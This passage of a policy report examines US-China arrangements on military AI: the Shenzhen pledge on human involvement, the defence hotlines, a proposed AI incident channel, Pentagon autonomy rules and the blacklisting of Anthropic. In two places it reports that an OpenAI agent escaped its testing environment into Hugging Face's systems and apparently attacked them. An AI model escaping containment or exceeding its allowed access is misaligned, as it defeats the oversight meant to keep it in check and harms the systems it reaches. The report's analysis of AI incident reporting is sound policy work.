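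Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting only weakly supports Bessent's account. In one sentence near the end of his remarks, after drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud, Xi says that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in the English translation published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua attributes the sentence to Xi alone. Its passage on what the two sides agreed mentions an action plan for the relationship, but not AI.

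Xi had also used almost the same words in July, when he told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", as Xiao reports. The sentence in the Shenzhen readout therefore repeats a standing Chinese position and would probably have appeared whatever Xi and Trump had said about weapons.

Some evidence supports Bessent's version. Xi's statement that AI must always stay under human control would include military AI, so it is broader than the pledge Bessent described. The American delegation in Geneva also said that week that the presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. But that account came from the same government as Bessent's and concerned different machines.

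On November 20 the White House published a summary of the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), *The Epoch Times* asked the White House for more detail and had received no reply when it published its article. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments had published the nuclear pledge on the same day in almost the same words.

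Most likely, Trump and Xi spoke in general terms and Bessent made their conversation sound more precise than it was. Another possibility is that Beijing asked to keep the military part out of writing. Bessent seems unlikely to have made the agreement up, because Beijing could easily have embarrassed him.

### Approving a campaign or approving each strike

Even Bessent did not describe the pledge consistently. In one interview he gave three versions of it ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"):

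- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first covers every military decision, the second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the start of a major operation. A hypothetical campaign shows how much the difference matters.

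Suppose a general orders a ten-hour air campaign against missile launchers along a coast. Software searches the area, finds 300 launchers and assigns a drone to each. The armed forces could involve people in three ways. The general could approve the campaign and leave the rest to the software. An officer could also watch the strikes and cancel any that looked wrong. Or an officer could approve every strike in advance.

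| How people are involved | Every military decision | Major actions | Start of a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General approves the campaign | Probably breaks the pledge | Depends on whether each strike is a major action | Keeps the pledge |
| Officer watches and can cancel | Arguably keeps it | Probably keeps it | Keeps the pledge |
| Officer approves each strike | Keeps the pledge | Keeps the pledge | Keeps the pledge |

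Under the last version, a general could approve 300 attacks with one signature. If the software mistook a row of fuel trucks for launchers, the general would still have kept the pledge, even though nobody had checked the trucks.

Requiring an officer to approve each strike is stricter, but it would not guarantee much thought. At three hundred strikes in ten hours, a single officer would have to approve one every two minutes. Giving each target ten minutes would take five officers working at once. A useful rule would therefore specify how long a person must have and what they must see, because "involved" could describe either a careful check or a quick tap on a screen.

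Neither navy is likely to accept the first version literally. Many American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and Chinese ships have similar weapons. A sailor who had to approve each shot might respond too late. The word "major" may be there partly to make a sensible exception for such defences.

But the word "major" also creates a more dangerous gap. A single drone firing on a ship during a peacetime standoff is a small action, yet it could start a war. If "major" refers to the size of an operation, the pledge does not cover that shot. If it refers to the consequences, a commander might not know an action was major until the other side had responded. Colin Kahl's proposed rule, which would require human authorization for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the size of the attack.

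### Doubts and replies

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agrees that people should make military decisions, but he told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Officers from the two countries could work through a case like the campaign above without revealing any software, and would soon find out whether they meant the same thing by "involved".

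Udinmwen notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, a breach would be hard to identify, let alone prove. An American officer who saw a Chinese drone attack a ship could not tell whether a person had approved the attack, and might not know whether the pledge required that approval.

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while trying to win the technology race. He answered that these were two very different things and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reports. A country can build the best AI in the world and still leave the decision to attack to a human commander.

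The separation is less clear in war, where much of the value of military AI comes from speed. Waiting for a person to approve each strike sacrifices some of that speed, and Bessent's narrowest version avoids the delay only because it requires approval just once. On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In the terms of the game described earlier, Trump was making T, the prize for racing alone, look as large as possible while his Treasury secretary announced an agreement on restraint.

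Bessent also defended the race on safety grounds, telling CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence, according to Frudd. Xiao describes an incident that contradicts his claim about Chinese models. During testing, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. If officials act as if only the other country makes dangerous AI, they have less reason to report their own accidents.

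Chinese commentators were more interested in what would follow. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He was referring to the whole relationship, as was Xi when he told Trump that their teams' communication needed to keep up. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said something similar, so the two governments at least seem to understand each other on this point.

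### Guardrails for two

In the same week that he agreed to joint guardrails with Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions can be compatible. Trump objects to rules from international bodies, and to any that would, as he told Fox News, "destroy trillions of dollars of value". An understanding with one other leader, particularly if it is unwritten, imposes neither kind of rule.

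His willingness to discuss guardrails was still a change from September. KJZZ connects it with growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. That would be a domestic reason for caution about AI, and it has little to do with military use.

Beijing would prefer a wider arrangement, at least officially. Four days after the Washington summit, Guo called for the UN to play a central role. In May Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had argued that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wanted to extend the nuclear pledge to Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the UN. A private understanding between two presidents suits Washington better than these proposals, so Beijing made a small concession on form by discussing AI this way.

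### New chip restrictions on the eve of the summit

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and the new rules were meant to stop this. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence.

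China's Foreign Ministry called the rules a classic case of economic coercion. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Xi welcomed Trump at Shenzhen airport, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Benjamin Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer in Hong Kong, told CNN that the rules and a spying scandal around Nvidia had made an unstable truce more fragile. Beijing denies the spying allegations. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also expected the new curbs to test relations.

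Xiao had warned against this sequence in September, when she complained that Washington sought talks while tightening controls. She is a scholar, not an official, but the two ministries' statements show that the government also objects to the controls.

The presidents met anyway, and 張 reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport in person, which he had not done for any visiting foreign leader since taking office. Beijing can also answer chip restrictions without cancelling talks on AI, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that high-tech manufacturers depend on. CNN cites a CSIS estimate that China's rare earth exports to the United States are still about 75% below their level before it restricted them. But the summit is a weak test, because both presidents wanted it for many other reasons. A working session on AI safety would be easier to postpone, as the long gap after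 Geneva shows.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Han Lin of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told CNN that the meeting would be the last chance to settle requests with Beijing before American politics changed. Democrats were to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and they also wanted tighter controls on technology exports.

The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan, which could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. The plan would need to specify which actions require a person's approval and what that person must check. The delegations to the next session of the dialogue may be an earlier sign of how serious the two governments are. If they include someone from the Department of War and an officer from the Central Military Commission, the people who would have to carry out the pledge will at last be discussing it.

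## Military hotlines and the AI incident channel

If a drone fires on a ship by mistake, or a program attacks the wrong network, American and Chinese officers will need to talk quickly. Any arrangement on AI safety depends on their doing so. The two militaries have had a secure telephone line since 2008, but China has declined to use it during some of their worst crises.

### Who can call whom

| Channel | Began | Who takes part | Purpose |
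|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime safety talks | 1998 | Naval, air force and coast guard officers | Review encounters at sea and in the air |
| Defence telephone link | 2008 | Defence ministers and other senior officials | Hold secure calls |
| Crisis communication working group | 2020 | Policy officials and staff officers | Agree how to communicate in a crisis |
| Theatre commanders' calls | First call in September 2024 | The head of US Pacific Command and PLA regional commanders | Connect officers who command forces in the area |
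| AI incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Not announced | Warn of serious AI incidents |

The defence telephone link connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, made the first call in April 2008. American officials normally have to request a call. Chinese staff pass the request to their superiors, and if the superiors approve, the two sides set a time and bring in interpreters. This works for planned conversations but not for emergencies, because the officer who receives the request generally can't accept it without approval. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

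Even a call that gets through may reach the wrong person, because China's defence minister is outside the chain of command for combat. A theatre commander, who runs PLA operations in one region, is a more useful contact. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Pacific Command, held a video call in September 2024 with General Wu Yanan, whose Southern Theater Command covers the South China Sea.

The maritime talks are held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministers signed in January 1998. It was the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries, according to United Daily News' *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026). Officers usually meet twice a year, once in a working group and once in a meeting led by generals or admirals. They review how well both sides have followed the rules for safe encounters that the two governments agreed in 2014. In November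 2025, they also discussed typical encounters to help crews behave more professionally, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. The talks can improve future encounters, but pilots can't use them to get help during one.

### Calls that failed, and one that worked

A Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island on April 1, 2001, three years after the maritime agreement. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a carefully worded letter of regret. That September, officers reviewed the collision at the maritime talks.

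Communication worked better in October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack. The crisis communication working group met for the first time, by video, on October 28 and 29. According to the Pentagon release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020), China sent representatives of its Southern Theater Command and of the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, which helps run operations. The next day General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the department's head, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that no attack was coming. This was an easier case than 2001 because both governments wanted to talk.

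In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, the annual defence policy talks and planned talks between theatre commanders. It did not say it was closing the telephone link, but the link was of little use if China refused to take calls. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs. China declined, and its defence ministry said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

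A month later, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) pointed out that balloons are a 200-year-old technology and warned that AI would bring new accidents. The shootdown was deliberate, so a call could not have prevented it. But Beijing's refusal to talk about a balloon that everyone could see suggests that it might also refuse to talk about a software fault that only one side understood.

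In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had documented more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the entire decade before. Counting intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon decided which intercepts counted as risky, and Beijing blamed the American flights. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a think tank in Beijing, counted about 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2023.

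The Pentagon's count of dangerous intercepts began in autumn 2021, almost a year before China cancelled the military talks, so the cancellation can't explain the earliest ones. After Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, American officials reported fewer risky intercepts. The talks may have helped, but Xi may also have told his pilots to be careful because he wanted better relations, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

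### More meetings since 2025

Contacts increased during Trump's second term. The two defence chiefs, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, met in Kuala Lumpur on October 31, 2025. TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reports that Hegseth then announced they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels". The wording was odd because the two militaries had already had a telephone link for 17 years, and it suggests that neither side relied on that link much. In December, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), the Americans asked for a wider range of contacts.

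In August 2026 Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, who commands the PLA's Eastern Theater, at a conference in Canada. Yang's command faces Taiwan, so he is one of the Chinese officers an American admiral would most need to reach in a crisis.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* reports that the American statements issued after the summit did not mention the new mechanism.

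The Pentagon confirmed the effort on November 2 and 3, when the crisis communication working group met in Washington. It said the two sides had discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, but gave no details and did not announce a signed memorandum. The meeting was the group's fourth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), which is not many in six years for a group meant to prepare for emergencies. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls it the first, but the group had already met in 2020.

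The maritime talks have been more regular, with two rounds in 2025 and two in 2026. The latest was in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Hegseth and Paparo may visit China soon, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026), though neither government has confirmed a visit.

### Insurance, or a licence to come closer

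American officials treat military communication as a safeguard against accidents. Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for China, said at a Chinese embassy reception in 2026 that the United States wanted this communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (Smith, in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Suspending it when a crisis begins makes little sense if it is meant to last through one.

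Many Chinese analysts ask why the two forces meet at all. American ships and aircraft operate near China, while Chinese forces rarely patrol off California. If hotlines make American patrols safer, Washington has less reason to stop patrolling. Some Chinese analysts compare the hotlines to a seat belt for a speeding driver. In June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

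The Chinese navy raised the same objection after the maritime talks in November 2025. According to 24 Chasa, the navy called the talks frank and constructive but condemned American operations in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea in the same statement. From this point of view, refusing to talk can be useful, because an American commander who doubts that anyone will answer may keep a greater distance, and suspending talks is a way to punish Washington without using force.

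There is little evidence that this strategy works. American forces kept operating near China throughout the suspension, so Beijing gave up the talks without pushing them much farther away. The Chinese analysts are right, though, that Washington wants safer patrols, not fewer. Smith said at the same reception that the United States could not simply leave the Pacific.

The licence argument is weaker for AI accidents, because neither country claims a right to release faulty software into the other's networks. Discussing such a fault would not make American patrols easier. This may be one reason Beijing accepted an AI incident channel. But the dispute over patrols would return if the faulty software were flying an American drone near the Chinese coast.

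### The AI incident channel

Before the September summit, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It could warn about AI agents that had escaped human control, or let one country explain that an autonomous system's action was not an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which cites Reuters. The second use is closely related to military safety.

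Both governments then announced the channel in their own texts. But Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists suggested several possibilities:

- Paul Triolo of DGA Group expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country.
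- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. If an incident affected nuclear command, she thinks word should quickly reach both leaders.

Sisson's distinction is sensible, but a government may have to send a warning before it knows whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack. Chan's threshold has a similar problem, because the full damage may not be clear for hours.

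Neither government has said which agency will run its end of the channel. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Both governments would also need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, since officials can't warn the other government about an accident that a company hasn't disclosed. These arrangements would suit civilian AI better than weapons, because a military that lost control of a drone would not report it to a regulator.

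The channel does not appear to be working yet. On November 10, Bessent said the two countries were still creating it, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He described it as a way for each country to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

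### A mistaken counterstrike, minute by minute

Suppose the US Navy uses software that can shut down computers attacking its networks. Criminals attack through hijacked servers at a Chinese port. Nobody in Washington knows that those servers also carry data from the PLA's coastal radars.

| Time | What happens | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The criminals attack a US Navy network | The Americans can trace the attack only as far as the port |
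| 2:01 | The American software shuts down the port's servers | No person has approved the strike |
| 2:03 | Radar screens go blank at a PLA air-defence centre | Chinese officers can't tell whether it is a fault or the start of an attack |
| 2:10 | American operators find the strike in their records and switch the software off | They know that nobody ordered it |
| 2:15 | The Pentagon asks for an urgent call | Chinese staff know only that the Americans want to talk |
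| 2:20 | The Chinese commander puts fighters on alert | The Americans see the fighters preparing and may fear an attack |
| 2:35 | The commander must decide whether to launch them | He knows what the Americans told him, if anyone answered |

The commander was willing to wait 32 minutes after his screens went blank. The Americans took 12 minutes to find the mistake and request a call, which left 20 minutes for a Chinese duty officer to get permission, find an interpreter, hear the explanation and pass it to the commander. If permission took two hours, the explanation would arrive long after the fighters had taken off.

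Suppose instead that a Chinese officer answers at 2:20. The Americans can say that their software caused the failure and that they have switched it off. They can also list the servers it hit, which would help Chinese engineers restore the radar data. The Chinese can check some of this by comparing the list with the servers that failed, and by using other sensors to look for approaching aircraft. Both sides can agree to keep their aircraft on the ground while the engineers work.

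The call can't prove that the strike was an accident. A country preparing a real attack might blame a software fault to gain time, and the call can't show that the Americans have left nothing else in the network. The caller may also not know the truth, so an officer who calls after 15 minutes might honestly deny an attack that his own country's software had carried out. OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to its technical report.

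An honest explanation could also reveal secrets, because the list of servers would show Beijing which computers the Americans could reach and perhaps how their software chooses targets. The caller might need an intelligence agency's permission to share the list, so Washington could cause delays too. Triolo told VOA that the AI channel's durability would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

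The case would be harder if the Chinese network also had software that struck back. The two programs could exchange attacks within seconds, so a call at 2:15 could only stop people from making things worse. The most reliable safeguard would be a rule requiring a person to approve any strike on a foreign network beforehand. The Shenzhen understanding might not require this, because an attack on a few servers might not seem "major".

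It is also unclear which line the Americans should use. Technical staff on the AI incident channel might understand the fault but could not keep the fighters on the ground, while an officer on the military line could reach the air-defence commander but might not understand the fault. The two governments could solve this by requiring the people on each line to pass urgent messages to the other line immediately.

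### Making a habit of answering

The hardware for such calls is simple. The Watch, a US military magazine, cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teletype link, which operators tested every hour by sending passages from books and other harmless texts. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack.

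Milley's call in 2020 also relied on his familiarity with Li. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* (2021), he reminded Li that they had known each other for five years. Such relationships are hard to maintain during Xi's purges. General Liu Zhenli succeeded Li and spoke to Milley's successor when top-level calls resumed in December 2023, but he is no longer on the Central Military Commission.

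Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue that the two governments should get used to talking before an AI crisis begins. Regular contact lets officers learn whom to call and how the other side describes an accident. A Chinese officer would also have more reason to believe the Americans in a crisis if they had promptly reported their small software faults for years, including embarrassing ones.

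The main objection is that China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, even though they had existed for 24 years. Cancelling talks between senior officers is an effective protest because it is widely noticed, whereas cancelling a routine test call between duty officers would attract less attention. But the duty officers would need standing permission to answer, which the PLA has been reluctant to give.

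The planned memorandum on crisis communication could provide both by requiring a weekly test call at an unannounced hour and a duty officer on each side who may answer without asking for permission.

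## What the US military has done

A hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and how often that happens depends on the weapons each military builds and its rules for using them. The United States publishes more of its rules than China does, so outsiders can compare them with its conduct. Since January 2025 the Pentagon has apparently left its main rule on autonomous weapons in place, but it has cut the office that oversees its weapons tests, asked for far more money for drones and blacklisted an AI company that insisted on its own limits.

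### The written rules

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. Its staff must use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the systems they build and use. They must try to minimise unintended bias and understand the technology well enough to audit it. Each system must have clearly defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life. Operators must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration of 2023 contains much the same advice for other countries.

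Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, has more practical force. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define them. So an admiral might judge every shot, or decide only where and when to release a swarm of drones.

The other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get instructions from an operator. The controls must show operators which actions the weapon will take by itself and how to turn its functions on and off.

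Weapons that can choose their own targets usually face a further check. Three senior officials must approve the project before formal development begins, and three must approve the weapon before forces receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or commanders want to attack very different targets, the weapon may need approval again. This partly addresses the concern that a software update can make an earlier review worthless.

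The review has exceptions, and some software falls outside the directive altogether:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Must senior officials approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts for listed types of warship and picks one to attack | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Drone that attacks a ship an officer has picked | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes | No |
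| Software that recommends targets to a commander | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon | No |
| Software that attacks foreign computers | No | No |

The directive, like China's proposed ban, would not rule out the drone that hunts for warships, but senior officials would have to review it twice and answer for the decision. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 rewrite, told Breaking Defense and other reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, but the requirements for testing and human judgment would still apply.

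The directive excludes cyber operations, which leaves a serious gap. In the earlier example of a mistaken counterstrike on a Chinese port, it would not have required anyone to review the American software or approve its attack. Other rules, many of them secret, govern such operations.

Targeting software raises a similar problem. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that a program can meet the directive's description of autonomy by selecting targets and directing drones to attack them, even if each drone only follows instructions. They want the Pentagon to bring such programs under the directive. That would matter in a campaign like the one against 300 missile launchers, where software makes the important choices before any drone takes off.

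Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon would not discuss the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So a Chinese officer can read the rule but can't see whether any weapon has ever failed a review.

### Which rules are in force

Trump put the directive's future in doubt on June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The five principles also seem to be in force, at least for weapons, because the directive applies them to any AI in a weapon.

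The same memorandum cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Trump's public text contains no such ban, although he also ordered a classified annex.

Trump set some standards of his own, which require military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A commander could arguably meet that standard by stopping a drone after its first bad strike, because the definition does not require anyone to approve the strike beforehand.

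The pending update could tighten or loosen the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends clearer definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The update would also be an obvious place to put the Shenzhen understanding into effect, but Hegseth does not appear to have issued any order that does so.

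### Faster adoption, fewer testers

Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to move faster on AI. On January 9, 2026, he sent its senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Under the strategy, the Pentagon accepts some imperfection in AI systems on the grounds that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

One section of the strategy, quoted by Defense One (2026), promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI in place of "Utopian Idealism". It rejects AI models with ideological "tuning" and requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The section does not repeal the five principles, but its contract requirement stops suppliers from setting limits stricter than the law. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons.

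The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost staff and may lose most of its funding. It oversees realistic trials of major weapons, and the directive makes it responsible for judging whether the autonomous weapons under its oversight have met the standard. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated other offices' work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Weapons may still be tested, because the armed services run many of their own tests. But a service that wants a new drone has less reason than an independent office to report that it doesn't work.

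In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was also moving to close its office for reducing civilian harm and a related centre that advised commanders. Congress had required the centre by law, so Hegseth could not abolish it on his own authority. Specialists in civilian harm help commanders keep track of schools and hospitals, and targeting software depends on the same information.

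Some recent rules are more cautious. Since September 8, 2026, Pentagon programmers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This gives a human reviewer a chance to catch, for example, a fault that an AI tool introduced into a drone's targeting program.

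The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS puts the group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

Congress may never approve much of that money, because the administration put its $53.6 billion for drone production in a separate package that has not passed. Senate appropriators instead proposed $6.2 billion in the regular budget for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That $3 billion is more than 13 times the group's first budget. The appropriators argued in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress needs steady funding as well as one-time payments.

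### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Led by a four-star officer, it would expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component.

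The command is still a plan, although some headlines described it as already created. In his memorandum, Hegseth directs the department to prepare for it by October 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). Trump could establish the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Congress might also have to approve the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants.

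Until then, Project Agincourt will bring troops, engineers and companies together to improve weapons quickly. Hegseth took this idea from Ukraine, where each side constantly changes its drones to defeat the other's defences. Under the directive, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review. A team that rewrites its software every few weeks would therefore need either very fast reviews or approvals that cover many future versions.

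Hegseth also wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. A real enemy will expose faults that a test range misses. But the directive requires the second senior review only before "fielding", which it defines as operational use rather than testing, exercises or experiments. If the Pentagon classed a drone's first battle as a test, the drone could attack people before officials had finished reviewing it. Most people would call a battle operational use, and the updated directive should say so explicitly.

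The plan for a command is not in itself evidence of recklessness. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command that would be responsible for joint training and doctrine, and crews who learn a system's limits in training are less likely to trust it blindly.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon asked the company to drop these limits, and it refused. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the administration designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military work.

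Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. He did not rule out such weapons in future, and accepted that they might become important for national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data that agencies can buy.

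The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but said the government should decide how to use its tools within the law. It also feared that Anthropic might build in restrictions that would make Claude refuse a legitimate military task. Both concerns are serious, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that the software will work.

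It is not fully clear why the Pentagon would not accept two limits that it said it had no wish to cross. One possible reason is that the limits would have given Anthropic a say in borderline cases, such as a missile defence system that fires by itself. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon was planning to build a fully autonomous weapon with Claude, and better evidence that it will not let a supplier forbid such a weapon.

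Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won a court ruling. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under a different rule. The judges ruled two to one that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They did not dispute the California judge's conclusions.

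The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a further appeal.

Trump's June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to all suppliers. It bars any company from being able to disable a military AI system, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops who depend on the software, but if suppliers can't impose their own limits, the main restraint on fully autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

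### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began its attack on Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The firmest evidence about AI in the war comes from the military. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, confirmed that they were using AI tools to sift through large amounts of data, and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That month the Pentagon also made the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a permanent programme. But neither Cooper's statement nor the Maven decision shows how carefully officers checked the software's recommendations.

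Other claims are second-hand. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* repeats reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That would be one attack every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show whether officers considered each target carefully. Many officers can work at once, and planners usually choose many targets before a war begins. Seven officers on duty around the clock could give each target ten minutes.

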